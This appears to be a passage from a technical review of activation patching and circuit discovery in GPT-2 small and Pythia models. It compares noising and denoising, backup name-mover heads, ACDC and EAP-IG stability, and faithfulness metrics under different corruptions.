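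The AND pattern also appears between heads. Noising S-inhibition head 8.6 lowers the logit difference by 1.21, and noising induction head 5.5 lowers it by 1.08. If the effects were independent, noising both would lower it by 2.30, but the actual drop is 1.79. The two effects overlap because head 8.6 depends partly on head 5.5's output. Vaidvanathan and colleagues found this overlap in all 36 pairs of an S-inhibition head with a duplicate token, induction or previous token head.

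### Noising and denoising with a name swap

A name swap removes most of the difference between denoising and noising. Both prompts are ordinary indirect-object prompts, so either can be the clean one. Suppose a researcher runs the model on "John and Mary … Mary" and patches in a head from "John and Mary … John". This is denoising if the second prompt is the clean one, and noising if the first is. Exchanging the labels also exchanges the right and wrong answers, and the measured effect is the same.

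If a dataset contains every pair of prompts in both orders, the average effects of noising and denoising must be equal, however strongly the heads depend on each other. Vaidvanathan and colleagues attribute the high rank correlation for a name swap (0.919) to the similarity of the prompts, but this symmetry could also explain much of it. Wang and colleagues generate prompts with random names in both orders, so a large sample should be nearly balanced. ABC prompts lack this symmetry because they have no right answer and so cannot serve as the clean prompt.

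Zhang and Nanda detected induction head 5.5 by denoising with S2 replaced. Because of the symmetry, noising with the same pairs should detect it too.

*The price of knowing how a network computes* (2026) uses prompt pairs that differ only in which name is repeated, and replaces the outputs of chosen heads in GPT-2 small at the last word. A set of heads had to score at least 0.9 to count as sufficient. No single head scored above 0.073 and no pair scored above 0.466. The smallest sufficient set was three of the four S-inhibition heads. Three single-head scores would add up to at most 0.22, so testing heads one at a time greatly understates the effect these heads have together.

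### Backup heads as an OR circuit

Name movers and backup name movers resemble an OR circuit, since either group can supply the right name. Wang and colleagues measured a 5% drop after knocking out all three name movers. A researcher who relied only on that result would conclude that these heads hardly matter, although they write the answer more strongly than any others.

The effect also appears in single-head experiments. Vaidvanathan and colleagues used ABC prompts to compare the two directions for every head. The table shows the three name movers and the four backup heads that Wang and colleagues described as behaving like them. All 144 heads are ranked from most helpful to most harmful.

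| Head | Type | Denoising effect (rank) | Noising effect (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | name mover | 2.58 (1) | 0.29 (12) |
| 9.6 | name mover | 1.09 (2) | −0.47 (142) |
| 10.0 | name mover | 0.82 (3) | 0.38 (10) |
| 10.10 | backup | 0.48 (4) | 0.11 (20) |
| 10.6 | backup | 0.31 (5) | 0.18 (15) |
| 10.1 | backup | 0.26 (6) | 0.11 (21) |
| 9.0 | backup | 0.08 (12) | −0.02 (128) |

Noising, the more common direction, ranks all seven heads lower than denoising does. The difference is largest for head 9.6. Its clean output strongly supports "Mary" when patched into a run that lacks her name, but corrupting that output in the clean run improves the model's answer on average.

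Head 10.7 may explain this. Earlier research found that this negative name mover suppresses whatever token the model is about to predict. When head 9.6 stops supporting "Mary", head 10.7 may suppress "Mary" less, and this reduction could outweigh the lost support from head 9.6.

These averages hide large differences between prompts. For 22 of the 26 circuit heads, the standard deviation of the denoising effect across prompt pairs was larger than the average effect.

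### Interaction effects

The interaction effect is the noising effect minus the denoising effect. In the toy circuits, it is 1 − 0 = 1 for an input of the AND circuit, 0 − 1 = −1 for an input of the OR circuit and 0 for an input of the ADDER. In GPT-2 small, the S-inhibition, induction and previous token heads have positive interaction effects, as expected for AND inputs. The name movers and the four similar backup heads have negative ones, as expected for OR inputs.

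However, a negative interaction does not show which other heads provide the redundancy. To find out, Vaidvanathan and colleagues measured each backup head's noising effect twice, first with the name movers intact and then with all three corrupted. A true backup should have a larger noising effect when the name movers are corrupted.

| Head | Name movers intact | Name movers corrupted |
|---|---|---|
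| 10.10 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| 10.1 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| 9.0 | −0.02 | −0.02 |
| 10.6 | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| 11.9 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| 10.2 | 0.05 | 0.31 |
| 11.2 | −0.36 | 0.24 |
| 10.7 (negative name mover) | −1.25 | 0.27 |

Three of the four backup heads that most resemble name movers hardly respond when the name movers stop working. Head 10.2 responds much more, although it normally copies both names equally and its own interaction effect is close to zero. Head 11.2 usually favours the subject's name but starts to help when the name movers stop working. No score for a single head identifies backup heads, so finding them requires corrupting groups of heads, as Wang and colleagues did.

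The effect of head 10.7 changes the most, rising by 1.52, while the effects of all eight backup heads together rise by about 1.06. By this measure, the model's resilience depends at least as much on a harmful head no longer doing harm as on backup heads taking over. Wang and colleagues had also noticed that head 10.7 became helpful after they knocked out the name movers.

The effect of heads outside the published circuit can also reverse. When the circuit is intact, corrupting the other 118 heads lowers the logit difference by 1.44, so they were favouring the correct name. When the circuit is corrupted, corrupting them raises the logit difference by 1.08, so they were favouring the subject's name. Whether these heads belong in an explanation of the task therefore depends on the state of the rest of the model.

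### Is backup a switch?

Two studies from 2026 found that backup heads respond gradually as the primary heads weaken, rather than doing nothing until the primary heads fail, as an OR circuit suggests. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) scaled down the outputs of the primary heads in five steps, from full strength to zero. Removing a backup head then caused a loss that grew steadily, from 0.047 with the primary heads at full strength to 0.076 at half strength and 0.104 at zero. Removing randomly chosen heads never caused a loss.

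*Every Ablation Is a Dose* varied the signal from name movers 9.6 and 9.9 using pairs of prompts with the two names exchanged. It sets the signal's strength, λ, to 1 in the clean run, 0 when the signal favours neither name and −1 when it is fully reversed. For most later heads, a straight line described the contribution to the answer:

contribution = a + γ × λ

A negative γ means that the head contributes less when the name movers' signal is stronger. Ten heads in layers 10 and 11 could respond to that signal. Seven followed the line with a γ clearly different from zero, and all seven values were negative. For head 10.7, γ was −0.89, so removing the name movers' signal raises this head's contribution by 0.89.

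On this account, the opposition is already present in the clean run, and removing the name movers only releases it. A line fitted to the results at three strengths also predicted those at two intermediate strengths, but this shows only that the response is smooth between the tested points. The study uses a different corruption from Vaidvanathan and colleagues on the same GPT-2 small circuit, but in both studies backup head 11.2 responds most, followed by 10.2.

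The OR circuit describes these heads only roughly, but it is still useful for predicting what noising will miss. A head that compensates for part of a loss hides part of the original head's effect, whether it switches on suddenly or responds in proportion to the loss.

### Interactions in other models and tasks

The two directions can disagree more in larger models. With ABC prompts, Vaidvanathan and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.509 in GPT-2 small and 0.15 in GPT-2 medium. For greater-than with 01 prompts, the correlation was 0.513 in GPT-2 small and 0.10 in GPT-2 XL. For subject-verb agreement with a number flip, it was 0.996 in GPT-2 small. A number flip is symmetric in the same way as a name swap, while an 01 prompt never serves as the clean prompt.

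Greater-than also has an OR-like pair of components, MLP 1 and MLP 2, each of which partly compensates for the loss of the other. The score here is the average logit of the years after the start year minus the average logit of the rest, which avoids the distortion from summing over groups of unequal size. Replacing the output of MLP 1 with its average over 01 prompts lowered this score by 0.37, and doing the same to MLP 2 lowered it by 0.52. Replacing both lowered it by 1.11, more than the sum of 0.89. Hanna and colleagues, who described the original circuit, could not have seen this because they did not test combinations of components.

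## Whether a different list of components means a different mechanism

Two corrupted prompts can lead to different lists of heads for three reasons. First, the corruptions may trace different information, so that each list is right about a different part of the mechanism. For example, an ABC prompt removes the repeated name, while a name swap keeps a repetition. Second, one corruption may disturb the model, as Zhang and Nanda suspect Gaussian noise does, so that some heads matter only in the disturbed run. Third, the search may be unstable and give different lists even when the corruption is the same.

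Three checks help to explain why two corruptions give different lists of components. Repeating the search on fresh prompts with the same corruption shows how much two lists differ by chance. Scoring each circuit under the other corruption shows whether the differences affect what the circuit can do. Comparing the suspect corruption with one that removes the same information using ordinary words can show whether the suspect one disturbs the model. For noise on S2, the comparison would be an ABC prompt that replaces only S2.

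| Explanation | Overlap between the two lists | Each circuit under the other corruption | Ordinary words that remove the same information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different information | lower than between repeated searches | fails in at least one direction | give a similar list |
| Disturbance | lower than between repeated searches | may fail | give a different list |
| Unstable search | about the same as between repeated searches | succeeds in both directions | differ as much as a repeated search |

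The two lists could also overlap less than lists from repeated searches do, even though both circuits work under either corruption. In that case the corruption probably affects which of several interchangeable components the search keeps. No published study seems to have applied all three checks to two corruption schemes on one task, but several have applied some of them to related questions.

### How automated searches use the corrupted prompt

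Most of the evidence on stability comes from automated circuit discovery, which usually selects connections between components instead of whole heads. ACDC (automatic circuit discovery), a method from 2023, works backwards from the output, testing one connection at a time. It replaces the activation sent along the connection with its value on the corrupted prompt and measures, usually by KL divergence, how much further the output moves from the full model's. If the change is below a threshold, ACDC removes the connection.

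ACDC leaves removed connections at their corrupted values, so each decision affects the later tests. If two connections carry the same information, the one tested first looks dispensable because the other still works. Once the first is removed, the other becomes necessary. A small change in the prompts can change which one ACDC keeps.

Measuring every effect exactly is expensive. By the formula in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, testing GPT-2 small's 32,491 connections on 100 prompt pairs would take about 6.5 million runs of the model. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates the effects from a gradient, which gives the change in the score per small change in an activation:

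estimated effect = (corrupted activation − clean activation) × gradient of the score

This estimate can fail when the score doesn't change linearly with the activation. Suppose the score equals an activation up to 1 and then stays at 1, and the activation is 2 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. Patching lowers the score from 1 to 0, an effect of −1, but the gradient at 2 is zero, so EAP estimates no effect. EAP-IG (IG stands for integrated gradients) averages the gradient over several points between the clean and corrupted inputs. If the activation falls evenly from 2 to 0, the gradient is 0 for the first half of the way and 1 for the second half, so the estimate is (0 − 2) × 0.5 = −1, which is correct.

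In *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, Hanna and colleagues compared EAP-IG with a simpler method that averages the gradient at only the two endpoints. Across six tasks, EAP-IG did better only on subject-verb agreement.

ACDC takes its replacement values from the corrupted prompt, and EAP uses the difference between the clean and corrupted activations. In EAP-IG, the corrupted prompt also determines where the method measures the gradients. The vector halfway between the embeddings of "John" and "Mary" corresponds to no word, so EAP-IG runs the model on unusual inputs even when both prompts are ordinary sentences.

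### Faithfulness scores under different ablations

In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) retested the 26-head circuit for indirect object identification, leaving the circuit unchanged but varying how they replaced the activations outside it. The circuit had kept 87% of the model's logit difference in the original test.

Replacing individual connections instead of whole heads, at the token positions that the circuit specifies, gave a median score well above 100%. Replacing heads with activations from single ABC prompts instead of averages lowered the score. The score also rose steadily with the number of ABC prompts in the average. The original test used about seven per template. Both results may occur because activations from one prompt, or averaged over only a few, still reflect the particular names in those prompts, which could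 interfere with the circuit.

The circuit also scored higher when the subject's name came first. Averaging each prompt's percentage gave much higher scores than dividing one average by another, and a few prompts scored tens of thousands of percent. Miller and colleagues point out that a researcher who had used another of these tests might have trusted the circuit less, or included different connections.

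They then studied a tiny transformer whose algorithm is known because its weights were compiled from a program. At each position in a string, the model outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One connection carries only the positions of the characters, which are the same in every string. Patching it from another string therefore changes nothing, and a circuit tested this way can leave it out. Setting the connection to zero destroys the position information, so a circuit tested with zeros has to include it.

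An earlier study took the correct circuit to be the one required when other activations are replaced with zeros, and concluded that three search methods failed to recover it fully. All three methods patch in activations from other inputs or approximate doing so. When Miller and colleagues had all three select connections and compared the results with the circuit required under that kind of patching, each method recovered it perfectly. The model has one algorithm but two correct lists, because only one of the tests requires the circuit to work out the positions.

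### How much circuits vary between searches

Even with a fixed test, the effect of a connection varies from prompt to prompt. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* measured exact effects in GPT-2 small and found that their standard deviation was often about half their mean. The standard deviation of EAP's estimates often exceeded their mean.

The study then ran EAP-IG on 100 resampled versions of each dataset, for the three standard tasks in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. It measured the overlap between circuits with the Jaccard index, the number of connections in both circuits divided by the number in either. The average was 0.56, compared with about 0.79 for newly generated datasets and 0.80 for reworded prompts, although the rewording test left out subject-verb agreement. It seems odd that resampling the same prompts caused more variation than using new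 ones, but this is possibly because a resampled dataset repeats some prompts and omits about 37% of the originals, which makes it less varied.

The study tentatively suggests calling a circuit stable only if this overlap exceeds 0.8 across at least 100 resampled datasets. Many published circuits come from a single run of the search, so their stability by this standard is unknown.

The same study also varied the corruption, but only by changing the strength of Gaussian noise. In GPT-2 small, it increased the noise in nine steps from 0.01 to 5, and the circuits changed with it. Their overlap varied most at a strength of about 0.2. This shows that the amount of noise affects which circuits are found, but not whether noise and a rewritten prompt give different circuits.

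Its results for the instruction-tuned Llama model can also be used to compare circuits found with two sources of replacement values, paired corrupted prompts and averages. On greater-than, EAP-IG selected 16 connections with paired prompts and 28 with averages. Their overlap was 0.571, or 16/28, so the larger circuit contains every connection in the smaller one. For agreement, the circuits had 25 and 24 connections and an overlap of 0.96, or 24/25, so again one contains the other. For indirect object identification, however, paired prompts gave 7 connections and averages taken separately at each position gave 6, with only 2 in common.

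A low overlap may therefore simply mean that one circuit is larger than the other. However, some of these circuits are poor explanations of the model. The circuits gave a different answer from the full model on about 20% of greater-than prompts, but on roughly 70–80% of prompts for the other two tasks.

Some of the instability comes from the search methods rather than the model. Wu and colleagues developed CEAP, an alternative to EAP-IG, and tested both on resampled data for all three tasks, using two sizes each of GPT-2 and Pythia. CEAP's circuits were at least as consistent as EAP-IG's and reproduced the model's behavior about equally well. Wu and colleagues ran the search separately for each sentence template because they found that different templates activate different circuits.

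Better estimates may not lead to a single answer, though. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched for a second indirect-object circuit in GPT-2, with a penalty for reusing connections from the first. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared 96, an overlap of 4.1%. Two random sets of those sizes would share about 46. With every other connection set to zero, each circuit scored the right name above the wrong one on every prompt. When that circuit was removed instead, the rest of the model scored the right name higher on about 46% of prompts, close to chance.

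Chen and colleagues conclude that a model can support one task through several distinct circuits. But their search optimises for correct answers in a model with over 95% of its connections missing, so it could find routes that can do the task but contribute little in the intact model. Either way, two searches can produce almost entirely different lists of components even when the corruption doesn't change, so low overlap alone is weak evidence that two corruptions trace different mechanisms.

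### Circuits for common and rare words

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou and colleagues combine a noise baseline with a transfer test to test whether a model uses different circuits for common and rare words. In their main task, the prompt has five random words, a target word, ten more words, and then the first five again. The model should continue with the target. The corrupted prompt replaces the second occurrence of the five words with random ones, which removes the repetition much as an ABC prompt does.

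They sorted words into four bands by frequency in the training data, matched the bands for word length, and added a fifth condition that mixed all four. For each condition, they ran ACDC on three fresh sets of prompts in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which produced 75 circuits. The table shows the average overlap between pairs of circuits. The last column shows how much a band's own connections helped with other bands, as a percentage of how much they helped with that band.

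| Model | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Benefit to other bands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 0.795 | 0.763 | 81% |
| Pythia-160m | 0.589 | 0.557 | 93% |
| Pythia-410m | 0.446 | 0.430 | 96% |
| Pythia-1b | 0.478 | 0.465 | 94% |
| Pythia-1.4b | 0.385 | 0.366 | 97% |

Circuits from different bands overlap less than circuits from the same band. The gap is small, but in every model it is too consistent to be chance. In the largest model, two searches on the same band gave an overlap of only 0.385. A researcher who ran ACDC once per band and found an overlap of 0.366 might well have concluded that the model handles common and rare words differently.

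The last column comes from the transfer test. Bayat Makou and colleagues started with the connections found in all five conditions, added those found in only one, and measured the gain in accuracy on each band. The added connections improved accuracy on other bands nearly as much as on their own, whereas specialised connections should have helped mainly with their own band.

The remaining advantage for a connection's own band was 1.6 to 2.9 percentage points. It disappeared when the researchers replaced activations with zeros and was no longer statistically significant when they used averages instead, so they attribute it to the corruption procedure and not to the model. The test with zeros is weak evidence for this in the three largest models, because it lowered the circuits' accuracy to almost zero and left little room for an advantage to appear.

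The connections common to all five conditions recovered only 14–71% of the full circuits' accuracy, but the connections found in at least three of the five recovered at least 99% in every model above 70 million parameters. The searches had mostly omitted different parts of this larger set.

Bayat Makou and colleagues also patched the residual stream at the last position from one prompt into another. In the four larger models, the output followed the prompt that supplied the activation at least 94% of the time, whether or not the two prompts came from the same band. This result supports a shared mechanism and doesn't depend on which connections ACDC selected.

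Transfer was less complete for whole circuits. In the largest model, circuits from the two rarer bands scored 92.1% on the two more common bands, but circuits from the common bands scored only 71.7% on the rarer ones. The researchers attribute this gap to size, since the circuits for rare words are larger and contain most of the connections used for common words. Even so, a circuit found on common words leaves out something this model needs for rare ones.

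A test that finds no specialisation is informative only if it can detect specialisation when it exists. The researchers therefore trained small models on a task with two rules. Depending on a cue at the start of the prompt, the model had to copy a word from the prompt or use a memorised table. In six models, separate experiments confirmed that copying depended on attention heads and using the table depended on MLPs. Circuits for the two rules had an overlap of 0.21, compared with 0.79 for circuits found by repeated searches for the same rule. Adding the connections specific to one rule did not help with the other at all.

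The results also depend on whether a test keeps individual connections or all outgoing connections from each selected component. When the researchers kept all outgoing connections from the components in the core, the core's accuracy rose from 12–62% to 51–99%. Tests that keep whole heads, as in the original indirect-object study, may therefore make an incomplete circuit look adequate.

### The same test on subject-verb agreement

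Bayat Makou and colleagues repeated the main steps with prompts such as "The curtains near the scaffold", where the model chooses between "is" and "are". The corrupted prompt flips the subject's number. The subject and the attractor come from the same frequency band and always differ in number. This produced another 75 circuits. The main comparison uses only the low, medium and high bands because the nouns in the most common band could not be matched to the others in length.

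Circuits from different bands overlapped about as much as circuits from repeated searches within a band, and slightly more in Pythia-410m (0.69, against 0.63). Connections specific to one band helped on the other bands 94–99% as much as on their own band. Only in Pythia-410m did circuits do better on their own band by a statistically significant margin, 1.9 percentage points. Connections found in at least three of the five conditions matched the full circuits' accuracy almost exactly.

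Unlike in the copying task, circuits for rarer nouns were not consistently larger, and in four of the five models transfer was better from common nouns to rare ones than the reverse. This fits the view that the transfer asymmetry in the copying task came from circuit size.

Both experiments varied the words in the prompt but kept the corruption scheme the same, so they cannot show whether name swaps and ABC prompts, or number flips and noise, lead to the same mechanism. They do provide a method and a warning about noise. To apply the method to corruptions, a researcher could keep the clean prompts fixed, run several searches with each corruption, and score every circuit with both corruptions.

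Transfer would then probably work in only one direction. A search with an ABC prompt that replaces only S2 cannot detect the previous token heads, so its circuit should score lower under an ABC prompt with three new names, which gives those heads the wrong names. A circuit found with three new names should do better when tested with only S2 replaced, because that narrower corruption leaves more correct information in the components outside the circuit.

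### Prompts that change the computation

Other studies changed the prompt's structure and found differences that are harder to explain as noise. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested the published indirect-object circuit on prompts that repeat both names. One variant adds "Mary was happy" before "John gave a drink to", and another adds one more mention of Mary.

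| Prompt | Full model's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference | Circuit divided by model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.48 | 3.12 | 0.90 |
| Mary occurs twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.29 |
| Mary occurs three times | 1.23 | 3.17 | 2.59 |

The extra mentions of Mary disrupt the model much more than the circuit. Nainani and colleagues traced this to the ablation, which leaves the duplicate token and induction heads active only at S2, which is always "John", and replaces their output at other positions with averages. The circuit therefore lacks the signal that "Mary" also occurs twice, and it suppresses "John" more strongly than the model does.

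A search for new circuits on these prompts turned up all the original heads and some additional connections. The new circuits shared 92% and 85% of their connections with the original. Comparing only the heads would have shown no difference, even though the original circuit described the model poorly on these prompts.

A head can also receive different signals in different prompts, as Franco and colleagues found for name mover 9.9. Their method uses no corrupted prompts, so the choice of corruption can't explain this result. But as Bayat Makou and colleagues note, they did not test whether a circuit from one group of prompts works on the other.

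Rai and colleagues tested whether circuits found on one variant of a prompt also work on another, using 136 pairs of variants from four tasks and three models. The variants differed in syntax, complexity or subject matter. Circuits transferred in both directions for 43 pairs, in only one direction for 86 and in neither for 7. They counted a transfer as failed only if the loss in performance exceeded the variation from resampling the test prompts. This threshold does not account for variation between repeated circuit searches. In the frequency study, the selected connections varied widely between searches, but accuracy varied little.

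Overlap predicted these outcomes poorly. Its median was 0.54 for pairs that transferred in both directions, 0.55 for those that transferred in one and 0.45 for those that transferred in neither. A single faithful circuit can also combine two mechanisms. Rai and colleagues searched for a circuit on a mixture of addition problems and questions about which object is in which box. The circuit they found scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the boxes, at least as well as circuits found on each task alone. Yet the circuit found on addition alone scored −0.17 on the boxes, and the one found on the boxes alone scored 0.12 on addition.

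These studies are compatible with the frequency results. Changing only the words mostly leaves the computation the same, while changing the sentence structure sometimes alters it. A new corruption changes neither the words nor the structure of the clean prompt, but it may change how much of one computation the search can detect.

### Narrow and broad corruptions

Heimersheim and Nanda recommend narrow corruptions for exploring and broad ones for confirming a circuit. A narrow corruption is a weak test of a finished circuit because the components outside the circuit still supply all the information that the two prompts share. In the broader examples below, the circuit has to supply more of that information.

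| Task | Narrow corruption | Still correct outside the circuit | Broader corruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | exchange the first two names | both names, and which is repeated | three new names |
| Greater-than | change the start year to 01 | the noun and the century | a new noun, century and start year |
| Subject-verb agreement | flip the subject's number | the attractor and the noun's meaning | two new nouns, with the subject's number flipped |

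The right breadth of corruption depends on what the circuit is meant to explain. Miller and colleagues recommend replacing activations with zeros if an indirect-object circuit should explain why the model outputs a name at all, and with averages if it only has to explain how the model chooses the right name once the context calls for one.

Scoring a circuit only under the corruption used to find it can also be misleading, because the search may have relied on features of that corruption. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* tested four indirect-object circuits for GPT-2 small with three kinds of replacement values. One circuit comes from Edge Pruning, which uses gradient descent to choose the connections to keep. A score of 1 means the circuit's average logit difference matches the full model's.

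| Circuit | Averages over ABC prompts | Single ABC prompts | Learned constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published circuit (26 heads) | 0.956 | 0.644 | 0.906 |
| ACDC (402 connections) | 1.167 | 0.887 | 0.869 |
| EAP-IG (6,498 connections) | 0.987 | 0.905 | 0.985 |
| Edge Pruning (256–268 connections) | 1.486 | 1.002 | 0.971 |

With single ABC prompts, Edge Pruning's circuit is the closest to the full model and the published circuit is the furthest from it, but with averages Edge Pruning's circuit is the furthest. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* had selected the circuits from Edge Pruning and EAP-IG partly by their scores with single ABC prompts, so Edge Pruning's nearly perfect 1.002 comes from the kind of test used to select its circuit. EAP-IG's scores vary least, but its circuit contains a fifth of the model's connections.

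A stability guarantee like that of Anani and colleagues does not replace these tests, because a search can consistently select connections that matter only under one corruption.

Name swaps would be a more demanding test than the three in the table, because they give the components outside the circuit specific wrong information. For example, exchanging the first two names reverses the position signal without changing the right answer. A circuit that scores well with ABC prompts but poorly with this swap probably omits some components that carry the position signal.
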